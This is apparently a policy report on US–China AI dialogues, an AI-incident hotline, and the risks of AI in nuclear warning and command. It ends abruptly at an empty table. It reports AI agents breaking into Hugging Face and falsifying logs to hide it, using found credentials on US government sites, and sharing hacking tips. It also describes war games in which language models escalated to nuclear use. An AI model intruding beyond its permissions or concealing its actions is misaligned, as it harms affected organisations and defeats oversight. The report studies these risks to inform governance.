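Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first US-China talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side and brought officials who dealt with science, industry and the internet.

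Each side explained how it approached the risks of AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their access to it. They published separate accounts and no joint text. A 2025 study from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, calls the outcomes "modest" (*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

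The Asia Society analysis points out that neither government put its arms controllers in charge of the Geneva talks. The State Department's arms control officials were pursuing human control of nuclear weapons separately. Twelve days before the Geneva meeting, one of them, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise of human control that the United States, Britain and France had made. Biden and Xi issued their statement that November. Pranay Vaddi remembered working towards it for a couple of years, so most of the effort came before Geneva, and the statement may have owed little to the talks there.

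In August 2024 the Chinese government said the two sides would hold a second round at an appropriate time, but they never did. The Asia Society mainly blames the choice of people. The channel depended on diplomats and NSC staff who had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority to deal with frontier models, and it lapsed when the administration changed in January 2025. This helps to explain why the talks ended then. It is less convincing as a reason why there was no second round in the eight months after Geneva, when Biden was still in office and could have sent the same team back. The approaching election and the dispute over chips seem at least as likely to have prevented one.

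### How the Treasury came to lead

The second attempt at talks came after a new dispute. Before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models, according to a commentary from Fudan University. The two presidents still agreed to talk about AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had not yet made a formal statement, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed the dialogue in informal remarks. Both countries were worried about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance,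 Beijing confirms* (2026).

Bessent got the job because he was already running the trade negotiations with China. In September he met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade team, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The Americans proposed there a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security (War on the Rocks, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue and part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

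Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time the White House announced the results first, and Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The table shows what each government said about AI after the three summits.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Informal remarks by Trump and Bessent; no formal announcement at first | The leaders agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI |
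| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026"; a channel for "AI incidents"; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent, in an interview: people must be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Xi: the two sides should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

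The September texts, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), match in substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said both governments would use Trump's term "super intelligence", but a day later the Chinese list of outcomes used "AI" throughout, even in English.

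Xi raised human control of AI in September, while the American passage on AI only set up the dialogue and the channel. He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*), which was probably a complaint about chip controls. For Beijing, human control is a general principle that is compatible with asking for more access to the technology and doesn't commit the Chinese military to anything in particular.

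### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

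Bessent had described two different rules, which a Pentagon official would have been less likely to mix up. A rule about "any" military decision would, if taken literally, forbid the ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which the US Navy has used for decades. A rule about "major military actions" would allow these defences and plainly cover a nuclear launch. Later in the interview he spoke of launching no "major military operation" without a human involved, which is probably closer to what the presidents had in mind.

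Even on the generous reading, the Shenzhen understanding adds little to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It covers more kinds of force, but having a person "involved" is a weaker standard than human "control", and only one government has described the understanding in these terms. Like the 2024 statement, it would not cover software that judges whether an attack is under way.

Bessent also said the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The article is weak evidence: it gives no details and does not connect the nuclear discussion with AI. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the published summaries of Xi's comments on AI mention nuclear command. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's comment on AI is one sentence among others on trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan.

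Whether the exchange due by November took place depends partly on which meeting counts as the exchange. The Korea Times took the September wording to mean the presidents' own meeting, in which case Trump and Xi led the exchange on 19 November. But officials were also preparing a separate round under the trade mechanism for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. It is unclear whether they kept to that date. If they did, Bessent and He probably led the round, since they had chaired the one in September.

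The plans for that round did not include nuclear command. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three topics: how to grade the risks of AI, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring other countries into the discussion. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That phrase could cover nuclear weapons, but he didn't apply it to them.

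The White House document on the incident channel did not name an agency to run it, describe how it would work or list the incidents that would call for its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still listed "who sits at each end" among the real questions.

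### What changes with the lead agency

The Treasury's main advantage is Bessent, who has a seat on the NSC and sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. Through the trade talks, he also regularly meets a senior Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, which Chhabra and Center never had. By September these meetings were routine, and adding an item to their agenda was much easier than starting a new set of meetings.

According to the Asia Society, the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a part in the talks. The Treasury also has no reason to employ people who understand missile warning. A Chinese question about how the United States applies its pledge of human control would have to go to the Pentagon, which has not settled on an answer.

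Running a safety channel through trade talks is also risky. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Treasury and State had helped to draft the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so Bessent was a party to the dispute. The trade truce is due for renewal in January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too, at a time when the two governments were more likely to misread each other.

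Trade negotiators are also used to getting something in return for whatever they give. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the AI exchange should not work that way, and recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from the main agencies. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control is worth sending even if the other side offers nothing in return.

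The State Department has staff who have negotiated notification agreements before. Its risk reduction centre exchanges messages with Russia about missile launches and could probably carry messages about AI to China. Its arms control officials are the natural choice for the nuclear side of the talks, though their bureau has just been through the 2025 merger and their under secretary insists that agreements be verifiable and enforceable. If State led the talks, they would be more likely to cover nuclear command, but any agreement might take longer.

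NNSA and CAISI could supply the technical knowledge for talks with China. The Asia Society thinks the easiest subject to start with may be AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. China's AI safety framework also lists the nuclear danger. But NNSA could tell Chinese officials even less than it told Anthropic, so the exchange would have to be limited to methods. CAISI has fewer secrets to protect, but it would be an awkward counterpart because its assessments of Chinese models have become a political issue.

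China divides responsibility in a similar way. The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and outer space, and it handles some questions about military AI. It represents China in disarmament talks, but the military commands China's forces, under a commission that Xi chairs. The department did not lead the Chinese side in Geneva, and a vice-premier responsible for trade now leads the Chinese side. A useful conversation about AI in missile warning would therefore need at least the two countries' arms control offices and their militaries, none of which has led either dialogue.

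The US and Chinese militaries hold separate talks. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). The public accounts of these meetings don't mention AI. The military talks may still be a better place to raise nuclear command than the Treasury's dialogue, because the participants work for the organisations that operate the weapons.

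### A hotline for AI incidents

The War on the Rocks article describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no verification or enforcement. The article describes nuclear decisions as a concern that both governments share. It mentions, with few details, a false AI-generated intelligence report that supposedly nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

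It is hard to judge how well Cold War examples fit talks about AI. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders, which the Americans used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to open risk reduction centres for routine messages. The centres began handling cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used that channel to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

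The routine messages are poorly suited to AI incidents. Under the 1988 agreement on missile tests, each government gives at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, with the date and the area. This works because the government plans the launch in advance, both sides know what counts as a launch, and the other side can observe the missile in flight.

A government may not learn about an AI incident until well after it happens. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power station, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report for a week.

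Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for this (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The Super Intelligence Force has asked Emil Michael to build the American reporting system, but the threshold has not been settled. Triolo suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country. That would generate far more messages than the approach expected by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack that shut down a hospital.

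The recipient also has to believe the message. If Chinese engineers found American software inside a power grid, and Washington said that a company's agent had got in by accident, Beijing could not confirm this by satellite, and a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the hotline a step in the right direction but thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Sharing logs and offering joint technical work might help, if the companies and the intelligence agencies allowed it.

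Obama's 2016 warning to Putin is the closest precedent. Obama could use the link to tell Putin what the United States believed and how seriously it took the matter, but he couldn't use it to prove the point or make Russia admit anything.

Incidents inside the nuclear command system would be the hardest to report. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication about them should quickly reach both leaders. That makes sense when the other side has already noticed an intrusion. But if an American warning classifier mistook a fire for a missile and an officer caught the error, telling China would reveal a weakness in the warning system, so Washington would almost certainly keep quiet. The channel is more likely to help when a commercial AI agent strays into a dangerous system. The channel's staff would need to recognise within minutes that the system was connected with nuclear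 forces, and know whom to alert.

An AI channel that carried a few minor reports each month would be easier to trust in an emergency than one that nobody had used. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, most of them routine, so the officials who handled them knew what a normal message looked like.

### The five recognised nuclear powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Their arms control officials have consulted as a group since 2009, with a rotating chair. The group's best-known product is the five leaders' joint statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Dean had this group in mind in May 2024 when he appealed to China and Russia.

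A five-power statement on human control looks achievable on paper, since only Russia has yet to agree. The statement would probably have to cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, because China has accepted nothing broader. Russia's agreement would still be valuable because the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and outsiders still disagree about how much of it is automatic.

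It is unclear whether the group's consultations in 2026 dealt with AI. The American and Chinese announcements about their own dialogue do not mention the group. Trump, Xi and Putin held a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, at which Xi called for regular high-level exchanges, according to Global Times. Such exchanges could lead to talks among three of the five powers, leaving out Britain and France, whose policy on human control is more demanding.

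Officials in the five-power group know nuclear doctrine well, but few of them work on AI, which is the opposite of the weakness in the Treasury's dialogue. They could agree on a sentence about human control without much help, but they would need military engineers to discuss which warning software each country uses. They also meet too rarely to deal with incidents, and the group leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

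### Mistrust or lack of staff

Chris McGuire, who proposed the American pledge in 2021, doubts that the talks with China can go much further. At a Council on Foreign Relations event reported by VOA, he said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, and neither wants to give anything away. He still sees some value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent himself called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against them.

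In November 2023 the heads of the US and Chinese arms control offices, Mallory Stewart and Sun Xiaobo, met in Washington for the first such consultation in years. China suspended these talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension is the best evidence for the view that more experts would not keep such talks going, since the right people were already taking part.

The Asia Society replies that even leaders who want to cooperate will get "a channel, not a process" if they have no staff to define risks, test models and follow up decisions. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Trump and Xi met three times in about six months, and AI featured in the results each time. The White House announced the incident channel in September, but seven weeks later Bessent still said the two countries "are establishing" it. Mistrust may explain why there is no definition of an incident,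 since a detailed one could show what each government is able to detect. It doesn't explain why the US government hasn't said which office will answer the phone, since that would reveal nothing sensitive.

US organisation seems to limit the incident channel more than mistrust does, but this is a modest problem that Washington could fix by itself. For nuclear command, mistrust is probably the bigger obstacle. Even a better-staffed American delegation would refuse to describe its country's warning software, and so would the Chinese one. Both might answer smaller questions, such as whether an officer always reviews a missile warning before it reaches the leader, but the American side would first have to send someone who knew the answer and had permission to give it.

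## A nuclear crisis in which AI shapes the warning

In a nuclear crisis, officials would have to rely on existing arrangements, because a missile could cross the Arctic before they could clear a memorandum or hold a committee meeting. Existing procedures are good at catching a broken sensor or a faulty computer. They work less well when software predicts that a rival is about to attack, because radar can confirm a launch but not an intention to launch.

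### From the sensor to the president

The Pentagon doesn't publish a timetable for responding to an attack. Most public estimates come from former officers, especially Bruce Blair, who served on a missile launch crew and then spent decades studying nuclear command. The table gives rough times for a missile fired from Russia.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket | Space Force crews |
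| 2 to 4 | Crews check for faults, and NORAD reports how confident it is that North America is under attack | NORAD's command centre in Colorado |
| 3 to 6 | An emergency conference begins, and more senior people join | A duty general or admiral at the Pentagon's command centre |
| 5 to 8 | The president joins and hears the options, perhaps in as little as 30 seconds | The commander of STRATCOM or a deputy |
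| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the warheads | Space Force crews |
| By about 15 | The president decides | The president, with whichever advisers are on the line |
| A few minutes later | The launch message goes out, and land-based missiles could leave their silos | The Pentagon's command centre and launch crews |

The radars may not confirm the attack until most of the president's decision time has gone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, which is closer to the missile's whole flight time than to the time the president has to decide. The same commentary warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut the window to under ten minutes. Satellites should still detect the rocket that launches such a weapon, but the weapon's low path would delay radar detection,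 so the president might have to decide using evidence from only one kind of sensor.

During the Cold War, the US had three levels of emergency conference. In the first, duty officers compared what was on their screens. The second brought in senior commanders, who could order bomber crews to start their engines, and the third brought in the president. The names have since changed, but officers still add people to the call as the evidence of an attack gets stronger.

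All of this begins with a launch, but intelligence agencies also try to give strategic warning, which means noticing that a rival is preparing to attack before it launches anything. Strategic warning has no fixed time limit and no standard second sensor to confirm it. It depends on analysts who interpret satellite photographs, intercepted messages and reports from agents, and AI tools are already good at sorting such material.

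### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (STRATCOM's predecessor) falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Duty officers contacted the satellite and radar crews, none of whom had seen a launch, and established within about six minutes that there was no attack.

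On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines and then about 200 more. Screens elsewhere showed different numbers or nothing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the data made no sense, and the same thing happened three days later. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

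Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later described a night-time phone call that reported 220 missiles, and a second call that raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Accounts differ on which of the false alarms this was.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, investigating for the Senate Armed Services Committee, counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months that had needed serious evaluation. Four of them had raised the alert level of some forces. GAO examined the computers and partly blamed management, because the Pentagon had made NORAD use a standard family of military computers that didn't suit missile warning. NORAD built a separate centre for testing software, and engineers changed the test messages and added checks for corrupted data. These changes were mostly to equipment and procedure, and NORAD remained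 responsible for judging whether a warning was real.

The officers solved both problems by bypassing the computers and asking the people who operated the sensors. They were also lucky in 1980 that the numbers kept changing and the screens didn't match. A mistaken AI assessment could look much more convincing, because it would come with reasons and every screen would probably show the same assessment.

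### The lines to Moscow and Beijing

Five days after the 1979 alarm, Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. The Soviet government had learned of the alarm, so US officials had to explain it. Several channels exist for such explanations.

The Moscow hotline carries written messages rather than voice calls. Its American terminal is in the Pentagon's command centre, where military staff who read Russian work around the clock and test the line every hour. They translate and pass on messages, but the president decides what to send. Text avoids some of the misunderstandings of a hurried call through an interpreter, though it takes longer. The president can also telephone the Kremlin through the White House Situation Room.

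Senior officers can contact foreign militaries directly. In March 2022, US European Command set up a telephone line with the Russian defence ministry to avoid accidental clashes during the war in Ukraine. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs can also call his foreign counterparts. Mark Milley called China's General Li Zuocheng in October 2020 and January 2021, after intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. Milley said that other officials had known about the calls, but some members of Congress accused him of exceeding his authority.

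The State Department's risk reduction centre also has watch officers on duty around the clock, but the agreement that created it left emergencies to the hotline. The centre could notify Moscow of a bomber exercise, for example, but couldn't settle a dispute about the bombers' purpose.

The lines to Beijing are newer and less dependable. The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The US has not announced any staff for its end of the new US–China channel for AI incidents.

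### A hypothetical warning, minute by minute

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. It also describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi suggested that a frontier model might combine warning data faster than people and perhaps more accurately. Even a few extra minutes would help a president decide whether to respond at once or wait.

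In a hypothetical crisis, Russian and NATO ships have been exchanging fire in the Baltic for two days. An American intelligence agency uses an AI tool to combine satellite images, intercepted signals and public posts. The tool estimates an 85 per cent chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear launch. Some of the evidence is good, including pictures of mobile launchers leaving their base. But a faked video of Russia's defence minister approving nuclear use is circulating, and the tool has counted reports about the video as several independent sources.

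| Minute | What happens | Who knows AI made the judgement | Who can question it | Who could tell Moscow | Owner named in public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tool alerts an intelligence watch centre | The analysts on duty | The same analysts, if they can see the inputs | Nobody yet | None for approving the tool's use in nuclear warning |
| 4 | An analyst sends a two-sentence alert to the Pentagon | The analyst, and the recipients if the alert mentions it | Intelligence officers at the command centre | Hotline staff, but only on orders | None for labelling an alert as AI-generated |
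| 9 | The duty general opens a conference, and NORAD reports no launches | Perhaps one or two people on the call | NORAD, but only about its own sensors | The chairman, through his Russian counterpart | The duty general for the call; none for the tool's judgement |
| 15 | Television channels show the video | Very few people realise it affected the estimate | Agency specialists, companies and journalists | The secretary of state or the ambassador | None for checking a video for the conference |
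| 20 | The president joins, and advisers recommend dispersing bombers | Possibly nobody who is advising the president | The president, through the director of national intelligence | The president, by hotline or telephone | The president for the decision |
| 28 | Bombers take off, and Russia notices | The same few people | STRATCOM can explain the flights but not the estimate | The president, the chairman or State | None with a standing duty to explain the flights |
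| 45 | Analysts remove the video, and the estimate drops to 40 per cent | The analysts | Anyone who hears about the correction | The president, if the correction gets that far | None for withdrawing an AI warning |

Classified rules may fill some of these gaps. A public directive on analytic standards also requires intelligence analysts to describe their sources and explain how uncertain they are. A careful analyst would mention the AI tool in a written report, but it would be easier to leave it out of a two-sentence alert, and easier still for the next person to shorten "the model estimates" to "intelligence indicates". By minute 20, the president may hear only that Russia is probably preparing to launch.

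The most useful question would be how high the estimate was without the video. The analysts at the watch centre could find out, but they aren't on the president's call, and the senior people who are may not think to ask. Vaddi admits that he can't keep up with AI specialists on what AI could do for his own field, and says the same of many nuclear policy people who now work on AI.

An 85 per cent estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Suppose Russia prepared to launch on one crisis day in a thousand, and the tool caught 95 per cent of real preparations but gave a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. Over 100,000 crisis days, it would give 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the real figures, because there are no past attacks to test the tool on. Independent evidence, such as the launchers leaving their base,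 would raise the probability, but counting the same fake video four times should not.

Shanahan warned in 2025 that an adversary could fake statements by leaders during a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation aimed at the indicators analysts watch. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, according to AI Frontiers. In 2025 the government also moved to close or shrink some of the offices that tracked foreign fakes. The FBI disbanded its foreign influence task force, the State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation, and the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to a similar centre. The agencies still employ people who can analyse a video, but the president's advisers would have to know which of them to call.

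The Soviet Union built a crude version of the hypothetical tool in the early 1980s. The KGB fed a computer model about 40,000 weighted indicators of Soviet and American strength, to help judge whether the United States might attack first. It also told its officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation, such as lights on late at night in government buildings. Because Moscow had asked for such signs, some officers reported ones that they did not find alarming themselves, and their reports helped to confirm Moscow's fear of an attack. The program increased the Soviet government's existing anxiety but did not start a war.

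### What AI war games can show

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known recent evidence on AI in nuclear crises. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

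At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a rule that simulated accidents made a model's chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Some later accounts misreported the main result. AI Frontiers, for example, wrote that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but that figure is the share of games, not of decisions.

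GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne accepts that the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But the result is a good reason to test under time pressure any model that advises on a crisis, since the model might seem cautious in an evaluation without a deadline.

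The 95 per cent figure is a much weaker guide to real crises. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory. One scenario included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", which is close to an instruction to strike first. Payne ran no matching games with human players, and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

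An experiment published in 2024 by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models significantly. Because it included people, the experiment is a better guide than Payne's study to whether models differ from them, though it too tests models that make the decisions themselves.

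Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes a more limited use in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026). He wants AI to estimate how a rival would react to different American strikes, as one input for commanders who make the decision themselves. In his example, a model predicts that an American conventional strike destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan would carry a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. He argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

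That condition is very hard to test, because no nuclear power has ever responded to such an attack. A commander could not tell whether the right figure for Hawaii was 2 per cent or 20. Payne's study offers a little evidence on prediction, since the models had to forecast each other's moves. Their forecasts were often close, but in 6 to 11 per cent of them, depending on the model, the opponent acted far more aggressively than predicted. Some of the worst misses came just before a sudden nuclear escalation. These were predictions about other models, not about Chinese leaders. An AI adviser could still help by listing reactions that the staff had overlooked, without giving percentages.

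None of these games involved a staff officer who received a model's advice, asked a colleague about it and then briefed a general. Staff officers might correct the model's mistakes, or they might accept them and present them more persuasively. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced officers the same simulated crisis with and without an AI adviser, and sometimes have the adviser give wrong advice.

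### How far people defer to machines

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify military aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with the least were somewhat averse to it. The bias levelled off among people who knew more. Nuclear officers who have had a short course on AI might therefore be more at risk than either beginners or experts.

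Colin Holbrook and colleagues found stronger deference in an experiment published the same year. They briefly showed 558 people images of simulated targets and asked them to identify each one as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The participants had already answered before they heard the robot's advice, so asking officers to write down their own judgement first may help less than hoped.

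No one in either group of participants was a warning officer. Warning officers train for years and work in teams. The tasks were also quick and unfamiliar, which probably made people less sure of themselves. But trained crews can defer to machines too. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had very little time to check, fired and killed both airmen.

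AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, because they are too confident and their voters would never forgive them. That is probably true of a president who is openly told that a computer recommends a nuclear strike, but it offers little reassurance if nobody tells the president that software produced the warning. The commentary also notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and in the hypothetical crisis the first idea comes from the tool.

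### An AI agent breaks in during the crisis

AI could also confuse a crisis by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company paused training of its newest models within hours. Former officials had warned in August that government systems could face unintended intrusions of this kind (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026).

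The known incidents were minor. In CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, OpenAI says its agents used login details they found online to get public Census Bureau data and reposted public Securities and Exchange Commission data on another site. Transluce, a research laboratory, said agents had also tried and failed to break into an Education Department site. The Los Angeles Times instead connects the login keys with the Education Department. No agency found that private information had leaked.

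The delays are more worrying for a nuclear crisis. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website in June, but the company didn't learn of it until August. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s risky AI agents crossed another line* reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations and that its review of past activity will take months. Other agents had spent about two months on a little-used German wiki sharing tips on cheating and hacking, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour (Satter, Reuters).

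Suppose that 30 minutes into the crisis, an American company's AI agent gets into the network of an Air Force contractor through a server in eastern Europe. Cyber Command, which defends military networks, sees an intruder looking for flight schedules just as the bombers take off. Its analysts could easily suspect Russia. If their report went into the AI tool, it would become one more sign of a Russian attack. The company might find out only a week later that the intruder was its own agent.

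A civilian agency that finds an intruder in its networks normally has to tell CISA within an hour. Operators of defence networks report to Cyber Command, whose commander has traditionally also led NSA and therefore has a seat on the NC3 oversight council. That officer is the person most likely to connect a strange intrusion with a nuclear warning. But no public document explains how a company's report that an AI agent was responsible would reach STRATCOM or NORAD during a crisis, or who would have to pass it on. Emil Michael's reporting system for AI companies could include such a step if its designers think of nuclear command as a possible recipient.

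A mistake about an intruder could have serious consequences, because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems. The intrusion in the example would fall far short of such an attack, and nuclear command networks are much harder to reach than a public website. The more realistic danger is that the intrusion makes officials more confident in a mistaken warning they already have.

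### Redundant sensors and trained crews

People who run the warning system could reasonably reply that it already handles bad information well. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended within minutes, even though computers were primitive and relations with Moscow were poor. Satellites and radars measure different things, officers can call the sensor crews, and NORAD has had decades to learn from its mistakes. Vaddi thinks such false alarms and accidents are possible but much harder to cause than they used to be, though he was mainly discussing safer warheads and missiles. AI could also help. Agahi notes that it might recognise a faulty sensor, a past source of trouble, from unusual readings.

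Satellites and radars provide a strong check on a false AI report of missiles in flight. If an AI tool reported 200 incoming missiles and none of these sensors had detected any, officers would have little difficulty rejecting the report. This protection depends on keeping the sensor data separate from the tool's conclusion and on certifying the software with that separation in mind.

It is weaker for a warning about preparations. In the hypothetical crisis, NORAD correctly reports that nothing is in the air, which doesn't contradict the tool. The crews' training doesn't cover the tool's sources, and they have no radar operator to call. The analysts who could explain the estimate work for another agency, and the people on the conference call may not know about them.

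A warning about preparations leaves more time, however. No missile is in flight, American submarines would survive a first strike, and a president could wait an hour for someone to check the video. An immediate American strike is therefore unlikely. The president is more likely to send up the bombers as a precaution. Russian officers, perhaps with an AI tool of their own, would then have to judge why the bombers had taken off.

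## Proposals for reorganisation, and the case against it

Most proposals for closing these gaps would keep the existing nuclear and AI offices and add a shared test, a coordinator, more money or more training. The most ambitious option would create a separate agency. The table compares five options.

| Option | Who would lose authority | Cost | Failure it would repair |
|---|---|---|---|
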